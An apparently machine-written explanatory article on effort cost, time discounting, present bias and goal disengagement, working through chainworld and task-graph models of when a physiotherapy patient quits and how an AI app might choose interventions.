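# How AI help changes effort, patience and the point at which people give up on a goal

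## Effort, delay and the decision to give up

Many goals require effort first and bring their benefits much later. Economists study them as cases of intertemporal choice, which *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) defines as choice among costs and benefits that occur at different times. Psychologists study the same goals in terms of effort, motivation and persistence. Both fields have to explain why people give up. On the simplest account, a person keeps going as long as the goal, discounted for its delay, still seems worth the remaining effort. Software can now change that balance by reducing the effort or by changing how much weight the person gives to later outcomes.

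*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient with an injured shoulder who faces months of physical therapy and has an app to help. "Frictionful" tasks are those that need long effort and give little immediate gratification. Every evening the patient does the exercises or skips them. The app can make that night's session easier, or it can make recovery feel nearer. Whether the patient then quits later than without the app, as one would expect, or earlier or at the same point, depends on how burdensome the session is, how much the patient discounts future benefits, and what counts as quitting.

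### Effort cost

Effort cost, or burden, is how unpleasant or taxing a step toward the goal feels to the person taking it. In *The Effort Paradox*, Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) distinguish effort from difficulty. Difficulty is a property of the task. Holding seven items in memory, for example, is harder than holding three. Effort is how intensely a person works at the task, and it stops matching difficulty when the incentive is too small or the demand too great. So the same ten arm raises can feel more burdensome on a bad evening than on a good one, and an app might lower the burden with a badge or an encouraging message without changing the exercise.

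Psychologists have long treated effort as something people and animals try to avoid. In 1943 Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work", which held that an animal choosing between two equally rewarded courses of action gradually learns to take the less laborious one. David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, point out that later researchers mostly inferred the unpleasantness of effort from people's choices and seldom asked how it felt. They pooled 170 studies that used the same workload questionnaire, covering 358 tasks and 4,670 people, and found a strong correlation between mental effort and negative feeling. Of 15 features of the tasks and samples, only region made a reliable difference, with effort feeling somewhat less unpleasant in studies from Asia. This correlation cannot prove that effort causes the bad feeling, but it held across so many tasks and groups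 of people that it is hard to attribute to one kind of either.

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, gave the cost a place in an equation. Their subject is cognitive control, the mechanisms that keep someone on a goal against distraction and habit. A "signal" is a choice of what to focus on and how hard, and its expected value in a given state is

$$\text{EVC}(\text{signal},\text{state})=\sum_i \Pr(\text{outcome}_i\mid\text{signal},\text{state})\cdot\text{Value}(\text{outcome}_i)-\text{Cost}(\text{signal}).$$

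If a good session is worth 10 points to the patient and a bad one nothing, and concentrating raises the chance of a good session from 0.5 to 0.8, then concentrating adds 3 points on average. It is worthwhile only if the effort subtracts fewer than 3. Because more intense effort subtracts more, the best amount of control is usually less than the maximum. The value of an outcome also includes the discounted value of the best choice available afterwards, so effort tonight can be worthwhile because of what it makes possible next month. The theory is about mental effort, so applying it to arm exercises is an analogy, but a fair one, since much of the difficulty of exercising at home is getting oneself to start.

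The equation also allows for a patient who quits even though the sessions are easy. *Decomposing the motivation to exert mental effort* (Shenhav, Fahey and Grahek, 2021) distinguishes doubt that trying harder will improve one's performance from doubt that a better performance will bring the result. A patient who does the exercises perfectly but suspects that they heal nothing has the second doubt, and making the sessions easier does not reduce it.

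Kurzban and Myers (2013) argue in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* that certain mental systems can serve only a few tasks at a time, so using them on one task means forgoing their next-best use. On this account, the feeling of effort results from comparing the two uses, whereas an older explanation attributed it to a physical resource running down. The burden of an exercise session would then depend partly on what else the patient could be doing, such as playing games or watching films on the same phone as the exercise app. *When do we experience effort?* (2026) rejects all cost-based accounts of effort, though it acknowledges that they cover both mental and physical effort.

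Effort can add value as well as subtract it, which Inzlicht and colleagues call a paradox. People pay more for furniture they have assembled themselves. College students rewarded for demanding tasks later persisted longer at unrelated tasks than students rewarded for easy ones. It is still sensible to assume by default that effort reduces value, since people so widely report it as unpleasant, but an app that makes rehabilitation less of a struggle may also make the result feel less earned.

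In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) measured how much money people would forgo to avoid a mentally harder task. If someone is indifferent between 2 euros for a hard task and 1.40 for an easy one, avoiding the extra effort is worth 60 cents to them. Dislike of the work is not the only possible reason for this premium, because a person who expects to do badly at the hard task, or who dreads failing at it, will ask for the same amount.

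### Delay

Time discounting means giving a reward or a cost less weight the later it comes. Three forms recur in the literature. Let $A$ be the value of a reward when it arrives and $V$ its value today, $t$ weeks before it arrives.

- Exponential discounting: $V=A\gamma^{t}$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the share of value that survives each week. A higher number means more patience.
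- Hyperbolic discounting: $V=A/(1+kt)$. A larger $k$ means less patience, and the weekly loss shrinks as the delay grows.
- Present-biased discounting: $V=A$ if the reward is immediate, and $V=A\beta\delta^{t}$ if it is not. The factor $\beta$, below 1, marks down everything that is not now, and $\delta$ then works like $\gamma$.

The table gives values for one small reward, a night's sleep without shoulder pain, which is worth 10 points. The parameters were chosen so that the three forms nearly agree at ten weeks.

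| Delay | Exponential ($\gamma=0.9$) | Hyperbolic ($k=0.2$) | Present-biased ($\beta=0.7$, $\delta=0.93$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 week | 9.00 | 8.33 | 6.51 |
| 2 weeks | 8.10 | 7.14 | 6.05 |
| 10 weeks | 3.49 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| 11 weeks | 3.14 | 3.13 | 3.15 |

With exponential discounting, a reward loses 10 percent of its remaining value with each week of delay. With hyperbolic discounting, it loses 17 percent in the first week but only 6 percent in the eleventh. With present bias, it loses 35 percent in the first week and 7 percent in each later week.

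The shape of the discount curve determines whether people keep to their plans. Suppose a patient can have either 8.5 points or, one week later, 10 points. When the earlier reward is still ten weeks away, all three forms favour waiting. When the 8.5 points are available tonight, the exponential discounter still waits, because 10 points next week are worth 9.00 now. The hyperbolic discounter values them at 8.33 and the present-biased discounter at 6.51, so both take the smaller reward. Similarly, a patient may sincerely intend on Sunday to exercise on Thursday, then fail to do it. Le Bouc and Pessiglione (2022), in *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, note that a constant percentage loss per day predicts stable preferences and so cannot produce procrastination. An exponential discounter who quits without having learned anything new is therefore following a plan, whereas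 a present-biased discounter who does so is breaking one.

According to Nofshin's *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), psychologists regard people as hyperbolic discounters, but reinforcement learning researchers usually assume exponential discounting because exact calculation with hyperbolic discounting is intractable. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take.

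*Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort* (Klein-Flügge, Kennerley and colleagues, 2015) found that effort and delay reduce a reward's value in different ways, although many models have treated effort as a kind of delay. Its 23 participants chose between larger rewards that required more effort or a longer wait and smaller rewards that required less. On one day the effort was a 12-second hand grip, scaled to each person's strength; on another day the waits were up to 75 weeks. As the hyperbolic curve predicts, the early part of a delay reduced a reward's value most. Low levels of effort barely reduced the value, and higher levels reduced it more and more. A curve of that shape predicted 84 percent of the effort choices, against 77 percent for the hyperbolic one. If rehabilitation works the same way, making a session easier helps more when the session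 is hard than when it is gentle, while bringing a reward forward by a week helps most when the reward is already close. Brief grips for money differ from months of exercises, so the result is better used as a reason not to assume that effort works like delay than as a measurement of this patient.

Delay also changes how heavy effort looks. In the main experiment of Le Bouc and Pessiglione, 43 people discounted future effort more steeply, on average, than future reward. The people who did so most strongly also procrastinated most, both in the laboratory and at home, where they had 30 days to return ten administrative forms. To a patient who discounts this way, tomorrow's session looks much lighter than tonight's, and a recovery that comes one day later looks hardly worse. The effect depends on wording. In a pilot with eight people and fixed dates for the effort, delay did not make the effort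 more attractive, and if anything people leaned toward doing it sooner. They preferred later effort only when the dates became deadlines, so patients may respond differently to a session set for "Thursday at seven" than to one they can do "any time before Friday".

Johnson and Most (2022), in *Taking the path of least resistance now, but not later*, found a related pattern with imagined tasks. Mental effort lowered the value people placed on a 20-dollar reward more when the effort was due immediately than when it was due in a day or a month. *Temporal dynamics of effort discounting* (2026) fixed every payment at one month after the experiment, whatever people chose, so that only the timing of the effort varied. Under those conditions, postponing the effort made an option more attractive only when the task was very demanding. An easier session would therefore have a further advantage, since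 the patient would have less reason to put it off.

### Disengagement

Disengagement means ceasing to pursue a goal, and the term implies no blame. Kappes and Schattke (2022), in *You have to let go sometimes*, describe it as the withdrawal of commitment in thought, feeling and behaviour, and stress that the three can happen at different times. An app's log records only behaviour, so two weeks without a session may mean that the patient has stopped caring about the shoulder or has the flu.

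Someone who stops pursuing a goal because of the flu has paused it. Psychologists call a goal "frozen" when a person stops working toward it but remains committed, and "shelved" when the person sets it aside intending to return. Even the person concerned may not be able to tell the difference. Kappes and Schattke describe an experiment by Mayer and Freund in which people dropped one of two competing goals, either temporarily or permanently. Those who shelved a goal felt less regret, but only some of them resumed it when they had the chance. Those who didn't resume had already devalued the goal about as much as the people who had lost it permanently.

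Failure depends on the outcome, so it is different from giving up. A patient can complete every session and still end up with a stiff shoulder, or can quit while recovery is on course. *Self-Regulatory Responses to Unattainable Goals* presents disengagement as a remedy when a goal has become impossible, because it prevents repeated failures and frees the person to pursue other goals. A later quitting point, where the person keeps going even when further from the goal, is therefore no improvement if the shoulder cannot recover.

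Delegating a task to AI is different from giving up on the goal. A patient who lets an app choose exercises and track progress still wants the shoulder to recover and has only handed over some of the work. A measure of the patient's own effort would show the same decline whether the patient had delegated or quit. Delegation does carry a risk of automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than its error rate warrants.

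People can also give up abruptly. Motivational intensity theory, which Brehm and Self proposed in 1989, holds that effort rises with difficulty as long as success seems possible and worth the effort, then drops sharply. David and colleagues describe one test in which people faced a mental task at one of four levels of difficulty. Cardiovascular signs of effort rose over the first three levels and fell at the fourth, which was impossible. Kappes and Schattke acknowledge that other studies conflict with the theory. Where the theory holds, people may be working hardest just before they give up, so rising effort would be poor evidence that they will persist.

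### The goal gradient

Motivation tends to rise as a goal gets closer. In 1934, Hull documented this goal-gradient effect in rats, which ran faster as they neared food. *Social information decreases giving in late-stage fundraising campaigns* cites human examples. In one, people who rated songs on a website to earn a reward visited more often and rated more songs per visit as they got closer to the reward.

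Discounting predicts some of this, since a nearer reward has lost less of its value, but a coffee-shop experiment in the same collection shows that it doesn't explain everything. Some customers received a blank card with 10 spaces and others a card with 12 spaces, 2 of them already stamped. Both groups needed ten purchases to get a free coffee, but the group with the head start bought more frequently. *Perceived Impact as the Underpinning Mechanism of the End-Spurt and U-Shape Pacing* explains the gradient by the share of the remaining gap that each step closes. With five steps to go, the next one closes a fifth of the gap, and with two to go it closes half. *Forcing your luck* points instead to the person's growing investment, which makes the goal more valuable.

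The app can make recovery "feel nearer" in two ways. It can lead the patient to give more weight to later rewards, or it can make the patient seem further along. A progress bar that starts at two out of twelve could do the second even if the patient is no more patient and the shoulder has not improved.

Effort can also fall as people get close to a goal. *The Closing-the-Gap Effect* cites research in which people eased off at that point because they thought they had done enough. A patient might do the same when their arm no longer hurts but is not yet strong. *Efficient integration of personal factors into the international classification of functioning* describes both possibilities for rehabilitation, with motivation higher either far from the goal or close to it.

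### The patient as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model of step-by-step choice that can hold most of these pieces at once. It has five parts. The states are levels of shoulder strength, together with one state for full recovery and one for having quit. The actions are to do tonight's session or to skip it. Transition probabilities give the chance that a session adds strength, or that skipping loses some or leads to quitting. The rewards are numbers: a negative one for the burden of each session, a positive one for recovery, and in Nofshin and colleagues' version a positive one for quitting too. The last part is the discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the path that led there. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the best policy is the one with the largest expected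 value of

$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$.

Nofshin and colleagues assume that the patient solves this problem correctly, though subconsciously, but the patient may still never recover. If the burden is heavy enough or $\gamma$ is low enough, skipping is the best policy given the patient's own parameters, even though it defeats the patient's stated goal. This is a useful way to think about giving up because it looks for the cause in quantities that someone might change, rather than in weakness of character. The model also makes large simplifications. It treats quitting as permanent, so it has no separate state for a long pause. Exponential discounting rules out the broken Thursday plan. The past matters only through the present state, so the model omits the pull of effort already invested unless the modeller adds it to the states. These simplifications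 make it possible to calculate the quitting point from a formula when the strength levels form a single chain.

Behavioural scientists had been measuring these quantities for decades before anyone built them into such software. In 2002, Frederick and colleagues reviewed thirty years of empirical work and reported "spectacular variation" in the discount rates that different studies implied. Since about 2022, machine-learning research, much of it by Nofshin and collaborators at Harvard, has treated burden and discounting as things an AI could change. Earlier systems that intervened on a modelled person had changed the person's rewards or states. Nofshin and colleagues added the discount factor, and suggested that an app might raise it through episodic future thinking, an exercise in which people imagine a future event as if it were happening now. Such an app would first have to find out which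 quantity is causing the problem, and this may not be clear from the patient's behaviour. Nofshin observes that a person who barely weighs the future and a person who sees little reward in the goal will avoid the same work.

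## How effort cost and discounting set the quitting point

In the simplest version of the patient's decision process, all progress lies along one line, from a weak shoulder to a recovered one. Nofshin and colleagues call this a "chainworld". They kept it small because an app of this kind has only tens to hundreds of interactions with each person to learn from, too few to estimate many hidden quantities.

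### The chain

Strength ranges from $s_0$, the weakest level, to $s_N$, full recovery. Having quit is a separate state outside this chain. The table gives the costs and probabilities for each evening's choice.

| Choice | Cost that evening | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | The burden $r_b$, a negative number | Up one level with probability $p_g$, otherwise no change |
| Skip | None, unless strength falls, which costs $r_\ell$ | Down one level with probability $p_\ell$ (relapse), out of the programme with probability $p_d$ (dropout), otherwise no change |

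At the lowest level there is no strength left to lose, and the chance of dropping out after a skipped evening is $p_{d0} \ge p_d$. Recovery brings the goal reward $r_g$, and dropping out brings $r_d$, which one can think of as free evenings.

Each evening the patient chooses to exercise or skip, and cannot choose to quit. Only skipping carries a risk of dropping out, so in this model people never quit on an evening when they exercise.

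Only two policies can be best from any given level: exercise every evening until recovery, or skip every evening. If exercising is worthwhile at one level, it is worthwhile at every higher level, because the burden is the same and the reward is closer. For a patient at level $n$ with discount factor $\gamma$, the value of exercising until recovery is

$$V(s_n)=\rho^{N-n}\,r_g+\frac{1-\rho^{N-n}}{1-\gamma}\,r_b,\qquad\text{where}\quad\rho=\frac{\gamma p_g}{1-\gamma(1-p_g)}.$$

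The fraction $\rho$ is the average discount for climbing one level, including the evenings when the exercises achieve nothing. If every session works, $\rho$ equals $\gamma$. If $\gamma=0.8$ and only half the sessions work, $\rho$ is $0.4/0.6$, or 0.67, so each remaining level reduces the value of recovery by a third instead of a fifth. The first term multiplies the goal reward by $\rho$ once for each of the $N-n$ levels still to climb.

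The second term is the discounted burden of the exercises. If someone exercised every evening forever, this burden would total $r_b/(1-\gamma)$, which at $\gamma=0.8$ is five times the burden of one evening. The numerator, $1-\rho^{N-n}$, removes the part that would fall after recovery, when the exercises are over.

A patient who always skips avoids the burden, but loses a level from time to time and eventually drops out. The value of always skipping is the discounted reward for quitting minus the discounted loss of strength before then. This value depends on the starting level, since a stronger patient has more strength to lose.

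Nofshin and colleagues define a threshold as the highest level at which the patient still prefers to skip. The quitting point is the same threshold expressed as the number of steps from recovery, which is at the other end of the chain.

### A formula for the quitting point

The two values contain nine quantities between them, which makes it hard to see what each one does. The following simplification is this text's own and not that of Nofshin and colleagues. Every session succeeds, so one session is one step. Quitting is worth a fixed amount $q$, paid at once. Recovery is worth $G$, each step costs $c$, and the discount factor is $g$. For a patient who is $d$ steps from recovery, carrying on is then worth

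$$W(d)=g^dG-c\,(1+g+\dots+g^{d-1})=g^dG-c\,\frac{1-g^d}{1-g}.$$

The patient persists while $W(d)>q$. Multiplying both sides by $1-g$ and collecting the terms with $g^d$ gives

$$g^d\,[G(1-g)+c]>q(1-g)+c.$$

The last move is to divide by the bracket and take logarithms. Since $g$ is below 1, $\ln g$ is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality:

$$d<\frac{\ln\dfrac{q(1-g)+c}{G(1-g)+c}}{\ln g}.$$

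The right-hand side is the quitting point. With $G=10$, $c=1$, $g=0.8$ and $q=1$, the ratio inside the logarithm is $1.2/3=0.4$ and the quitting point is 4.11, so the patient works from four steps away and quits at five. Calculating $W(d)$ directly confirms this. Carrying on is worth 7.00 points at one step from recovery, 4.60 at two, 2.68 at three, 1.14 at four and slightly less than zero at five, while quitting is always worth 1.

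| Change from the starting case | Quitting point | Farthest distance at which the patient works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 4 steps |
| Cost halved ($c=0.5$) | 5.70 | 5 steps |
| More patience ($g=0.9$) | 5.67 | 5 steps |
| Both | 8.70 | 8 steps |
| Higher cost ($c=1.5$) | 3.24 | 3 steps |
| Less patience ($g=0.7$) | 3.15 | 3 steps |
| Better alternative ($q=2$) | 3.42 | 3 steps |

Halving the cost alone adds 1.60 steps to the quitting point, and raising the discount factor alone adds 1.57. Together they bring it to 8.70, which is more than the 7.27 that adding the two gains would give. A more patient person gives more weight to recovery, but also to the evenings of exercise that come before it. When $g$ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the burden of exercising forever, $c/(1-g)$, doubles from 5 points to 10, which offsets part of the benefit of patience. Halving the cost brings the burden back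 to 5, so the ratio inside the logarithm returns to its starting value of 0.4 and only $\ln g$ has changed. Each step now costs half as much and loses about half as much value to delay, so the patient can face about twice as many.

Reducing either discounting or effort cost alone can raise the quitting point only so far. As $g$ approaches 1, the quitting point approaches $(G-q)/c$, which is 9 steps in the starting case, because even a patient who does not discount at all will not do nine points' worth of work for a gain of nine points. If the exercises take no effort, a patient with $g=0.8$ still quits beyond 10.3 steps, because the discounted value of recovery is then less than the 1 point available today.

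Some improvements don't change any behavior that an app could observe. Raising the value of recovery from 10 to 12 moves the quitting point to 4.67, but the patient still works from four steps away and quits at five. The patient's distance from recovery matters as much as the size of the change. Halving the effort cost makes a patient five steps away work instead of quit, but it doesn't change the behavior of a patient three steps away, who was already working, or of one seven steps away, who still quits.

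The formula also covers sessions that sometimes fail if the $\ln g$ in the denominator is replaced with the logarithm of $\rho$, the average discount per level. If only half the sessions add strength, the quitting point in the starting case falls from 4.11 to 2.26. This matters for any app that makes exercise easier by making it gentler. If the gentler sessions take half the effort but work half as often, the quitting point is 3.14, which is closer to recovery than the 4.11 without the app.

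These numbers are in arbitrary units, and multiplying $G$, $c$ and $q$ by the same factor leaves the quitting point unchanged. Under the model's assumptions, they show which way each quantity moves the quitting point, but they don't predict how many sessions a real patient will do. Nofshin and colleagues describe their chainworlds as "not psychologically verified".

### When more patience favours quitting

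If $q$ is fixed, a higher discount factor always moves the quitting point farther from the goal. Every burden comes before the reward, so at the point of indifference, discounting the future less raises the present value of the reward more than that of the burdens. But people often give up one long project for another, and then greater patience makes the alternative more valuable too.

Suppose the patient could spend the same evenings on a language course that takes no effort and brings 10 points when it ends, ten steps from now. At $g=0.8$, the course is worth $10\times0.8^{10}$, or 1.07, today. A patient four steps from recovery values carrying on with the exercises at 1.14, and so does them. At $g=0.9$, carrying on is worth 3.12 but the course is worth 3.49, so the more patient person drops the exercises. The quitting point moves from 4.05 to 3.74 steps from recovery.

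The course gains more because its reward is farther away. Patience leads people to favour whichever project has more of its value in the distant future. Recovery is the more distant reward only if the alternative brings its reward soon, as an evening of television does. The patient who leaves for the course has not necessarily made a mistake, although an app that records only exercise sessions would show a failure.

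The full chainworld has a mild form of this effect because the reward for quitting, $r_d$, arrives only when the patient drops out. At the lowest level, with a one-in-ten chance of dropping out after each skipped evening, discounting over the wait multiplies $r_d$ by 0.29 when $\gamma=0.8$ and by 0.47 when $\gamma=0.9$, an increase of about two thirds. The same change in $\gamma$ raises the discounted value of a reward four certain steps away by 60 percent. Raising a patient's discount factor therefore does less in the full model than the simplified formula suggests, unless quitting pays off quickly.

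### Starting and then abandoning

People who discount at a constant rate don't start a project and then abandon it unless something changes along the way. They start only if the project is worth more than quitting, even after counting the first cost and the first delay. Once the first step is behind them, what remains is worth even more. So if a patient in the chain stops halfway, something must have changed. For example, if pain raises the cost of a session from 1 to 1.5, the quitting point falls to 3.24 steps from recovery, and someone four steps away is now beyond it.

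Present bias can make people quit without any such change. The following example extends a two-step one from Kleinberg and Oren's *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014). A patient counts everything later than the present step at half its value ($\beta=0.5$, with no further discounting). The first step, learning the exercises, costs 2, and the second, a demanding strengthening course, costs 4. Recovery is worth 7, which is 1 more than the total cost, so the project is worth doing. At each step the patient compares the cost ahead with half the reward, 3.5.

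| Costs | How the cost looks at the start | How it looks at the second step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, then 4 | $2+\tfrac12\cdot4=4$ | | Never starts: 0 points |
| 1, then 4 | $1+\tfrac12\cdot4=3$ | 4 | Starts, then quits: 1 point lost |
| 2, then 2 | $2+\tfrac12\cdot2=3$ | 2 | Finishes: 3 points gained |

Without help, the patient never starts. An app that halves the effort of the first step, perhaps with an excellent introduction to the exercises, gets the patient to start. But the second step takes as much effort as before, and when the patient reaches it, they no longer discount that effort by half. The patient quits after 1 point of wasted effort and would have been better off without the app. Help with the second step makes both steps acceptable, although it comes later and may look less urgent.

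A change in patience can do the same harm. When the effort costs are 1 and 4, a person starts if $\beta$ is at least $1/3$ but finishes only if it is at least $4/7$. Anyone in between starts and then quits. If an app raised someone's $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.5, they would go from never starting to quitting after the first step, and their effort would be wasted. Raising it to 0.6 would get them to recovery. The rise to 0.5 would still look like progress on the app's dashboard, because more people would start.

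Moving effort from one step to the other, without reducing the total, can be enough to get the patient to finish. If the patient could do half a point of the strengthening work early, the steps would take 1.5 and 3.5 points of effort, and the patient would finish.

Left to themselves, people tend to put off effort. In *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) consider someone who has 12 hours of unpleasant work and can work at most 8 hours a day. A present-biased person plans to do 4 hours today and 8 tomorrow, the split most likely to lead them to start the work but not finish it.

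Their model has two stages, no deadline, and a benefit $v$ in every period after the project is finished. What a present-biased person does in it depends on self-knowledge. "Sophisticated" people foresee their own bias, so they never start what they won't finish. "Naive" people expect to behave well from tomorrow on. When long-run discounting is negligible, a naive person completes a stage only if its cost is below

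$$\frac{\beta v}{1-\beta}.$$

Doing the stage today instead of tomorrow makes it feel more costly by $(1-\beta)$ times its cost, but brings the benefits forward by one period, which is worth $\beta v$ to the person now. If the first amount is larger, the person waits until tomorrow and then faces the same choice again. With $\beta=0.5$, this happens whenever the stage's cost exceeds $v$. If recovery brings 3 points per period, a naive patient facing stages that cost 1 and 4 points does the first and postpones the second forever. Unlike the patient in the table, this one never decides that the second stage isn't worth it.

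Naive people are most likely to finish when a given total effort is split equally between the two stages. If one stage has to be harder, it should come first, because a person who is put off by it then wastes no effort. When the harder stage comes second, the wasted effort has no upper limit. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, however much effort the first stage takes, there is some second-stage effort and some benefit for which a person will complete the first stage and never the second. Partial self-knowledge can be worse than none, because a person who knows about the bias but underestimates it may start and then fail to finish, where a fully naive person would never have started.

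Even a weak bias can keep someone from finishing. In one example, a doctoral student tries out ideas, at an effort cost of 20 each, until one looks good enough, and then faces an effort cost of 95 to write it up. With $\beta=0.99$, a bias of one percent, a naive student tries between 15 and 16 ideas on average and has a 48 percent chance of ever finishing the dissertation. A student without the bias searches about as long and always finishes. This result assumes the student can postpone the work indefinitely, so a submission deadline would change it.

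Deadlines do not remove the problem altogether. *Analytically Tractable Models for Decision Making under Present Bias* (Akagi, Marumo and Kurashima, 2023) models people who have a fixed period to reach a goal and can divide the work as they like. Effort rises faster than progress, because ten hours of exercise in one day is more than ten times as hard as one hour. Suppose that the patient needs 3 units of progress in two weeks, that effort is the square of each week's progress, and that $\beta$ is 0.5 and the reward 7, as before. If the patient divided the work evenly, the effort would be 2.25 a week and the patient would finish. In the first week, however, the plan that seems easiest is 1 unit now and 2 later. Without any app or employer imposing it, the patient therefore chooses an effort of 1 and then 4, the same schedule that the patient in the table abandons.

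In the model, some combination of goal and reward will lead a person to start and then quit if their $\beta$ is below a threshold, which is 0.62 in the two-week example. People with a higher $\beta$ either finish or never start. The threshold is higher when a burst of effort is easier, because people then rely on catching up at the end.

Low long-run patience cannot cause abandonment by itself, but Akagi and Kurashima (2025) find in *Delta Matters* that it makes abandonment more likely in people who are also present-biased. They add the ordinary discount factor $\delta$ to the model, with lower values meaning less patience. In the two-week example, lowering $\delta$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.62 to 0.73. Someone who discounts next week's effort more heavily leaves more of it for next week, so the final step grows. The simple quitting-point formula leaves out this effect, which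 gives an app a reason to work on patience.

In the same models, a goal-setter can exploit present bias by setting a goal out of reach. A present-biased person can do more total work toward that goal than toward any goal they would complete, and the goal-setter never has to pay the reward. Akagi and Kurashima find the effect strongest when $\beta$ is low and $\delta$ is high, that is, in people who put off today's work but care a great deal about a distant prize. When the reward is attainable, Akagi and colleagues find that people with a weak present bias make the most progress for a single payment at the end, while those with a strong bias do so for smaller, more frequent payments.

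### Task graphs

A chain has only one route to the goal, but most real projects have several. Kleinberg and Oren represent a project as a task graph with no loops, in which nodes are stages of progress and arrows are possible steps, each with a cost. At each node, the person adds up the cost of every route to the goal, counting the next step in full and later steps at $\beta$ times their cost. The person then takes the first step of the route with the lowest total, or quits if even that total exceeds $\beta$ times the reward. At the next node the person recalculates and may change course. In the model, people do not foresee these changes of mind, and present bias is the only form of discounting.

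The first main result concerns wasted effort and builds on a story by the economist George Akerlof, who put off posting a parcel every day for months, always intending to send it the next day. In the worst version, the task grows while it waits. Suppose that it takes 1 unit of effort today and half as much again each day, and that $\beta$ is 0.5. Doing it tomorrow would take 1.5 units, but this feels like only 0.75 today, so the person waits. The same comparison holds each day, and after ten days the task takes 57.7 units. The ratio of the effort people spend to the effort they needed to spend can thus grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Kleinberg and Oren prove that wherever it does, the graph contains a large copy of Akerlof's pattern, which is a line of days, each with its own direct route to the goal, so an adviser can look for this one structure to find the most wasteful kind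 of procrastination.

The second result is that people with different values of the bias $\beta$ follow at most as many different paths as there are arrows in the graph, even though $\beta$ can take any value between 0 and 1. A helper who doesn't know someone's exact bias therefore still has a manageable number of paths to consider.

Third, taking options away can help people, but only if they have present bias. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student with $\beta=0.5$ on a three-week course with two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both. Passing is worth 16. The student puts both projects off until the last week, then drops out because the effort of 9 exceeds the reward, which is discounted to 8. If the instructor requires the first project by the end of the second week, the student does one project in each of the last two weeks and passes.

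The options that remain can affect whether someone reaches a goal even if nobody takes them. In another of Kleinberg and Oren's graphs, a person starts only because an attractive route seems open, finds on arrival that it takes too much effort, and reaches the goal by a different route. They compare this with someone who takes up the violin hoping to become a concert soloist and ends up a contented amateur. They note that a designer could also use such a structure to deceive people.

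Their last result concerns dividing one task into steps for a population in which every value of $\beta$ is equally common. If the task has effort cost $C$ and reward $R$, a share $(1-C/R)^{1/k}$ of people finish under the best division into $k$ steps. When $C$ is 12 and $R$ is 16, 25 percent finish the undivided task, 50 percent finish with two steps and 71 percent finish with four. The best two-step division puts a step with effort cost 4 before one with effort cost 8, and everyone who starts it finishes.

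Putting the lighter step first works here, even though a light first step trapped the patient, because the second steps differ. A person with $\beta=0.5$ is just willing to put in effort of 8 for a reward of 16, but not effort of 4 for a reward of 7. An easy beginning is safe only if the person will still accept the hardest later step when it arrives. O'Donoghue and Rabin instead favour equal stages. Their project yields benefits forever and is always worth doing, so only the largest stage can stop a naive person. With a single fixed reward, the work still to come also affects the first decision, so the first step has to be smaller to compensate.

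Halpern and Saraf (2023), in *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents*, extend this to whole graphs, with automated to-do lists as one intended use. When a step on the least-effort route is split into two chunks for a person with $\beta=0.5$, they find that the first chunk should be a third of the work. The person then treats that step as if the present counted 1.33 times as much as the future, instead of twice as much. With enough chunks on every step, the total effort comes within a constant factor of the minimum. They assume that a task can be cut anywhere and that resuming it takes no effort. The second assumption is doubtful for home exercise, where starting is often the hard part, so a real app would probably do better with fewer chunks than the theory recommends.

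Finding the best change to a graph is much harder than predicting what one person will do in it. Kleinberg and Oren left open how hard it is to decide which steps to remove so that a person reaches the goal. Halpern and Saraf report that this problem was later proved NP-hard, so no known general method stays fast as the graph grows. Deciding where to place a limited budget of rewards along the way is also NP-hard.

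*Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) studies a helper who can add or remove steps and wants the person to complete certain important steps on the way to the goal. Choosing which steps to add or remove remains computationally hard even when the graph of steps is nearly a tree, but it becomes manageable if the routes to the goal also have few different total effort costs.

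They illustrate it with Bob, an engineer who plans to skip the proper evaluation of a product, and Alice, who leads the team. Alice blocks his shortcut, but he switches to another route that avoids the evaluation. She then adds a low-effort link from that route to the thorough one. Bob starts on the easy route as before, and at the next decision the link seems to take less effort than continuing, so he crosses over and completes the evaluation. He would have refused the thorough route if she had offered it at the start.

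## How an AI can decide when to intervene

Alice could steer Bob because she knew how he would choose at every stage. An app that helps someone with an injured shoulder starts without that knowledge. It has to learn from a few weeks of sessions how burdensome the patient finds the exercises and how steeply they discount the future, while deciding every evening whether to intervene. Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning, the framework that Nofshin and colleagues built around their chainworlds, treats the app's decision problem as a second Markov decision process, in which the patient is part of the AI's environment.

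### The AI's side of the problem

Each evening the AI observes the patient's strength and whether the patient exercised last time. It can then do only one of three things: reduce the burden of the session, raise the patient's discount factor, or do nothing.

The AI's rewards differ from the patient's. Its reward rises when the patient recovers, and falls when the patient quits and each time the AI intervenes. Without the penalty for intervening, the AI could simply intervene every evening.

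To plan, the AI needs to predict how likely the patient is to exercise, given an intervention, and how likely a session is to add strength. An intervention such as a badge changes only the first probability. Nofshin and colleagues have the AI fit a chainworld to the patient's record instead of learning these probabilities by trial and error, separately for every level of strength. Fitting the chainworld requires estimating eleven numbers, however many levels there are. Nine are in the patient's value formulas, and the other two describe how strongly each of the two interventions affects the patient.

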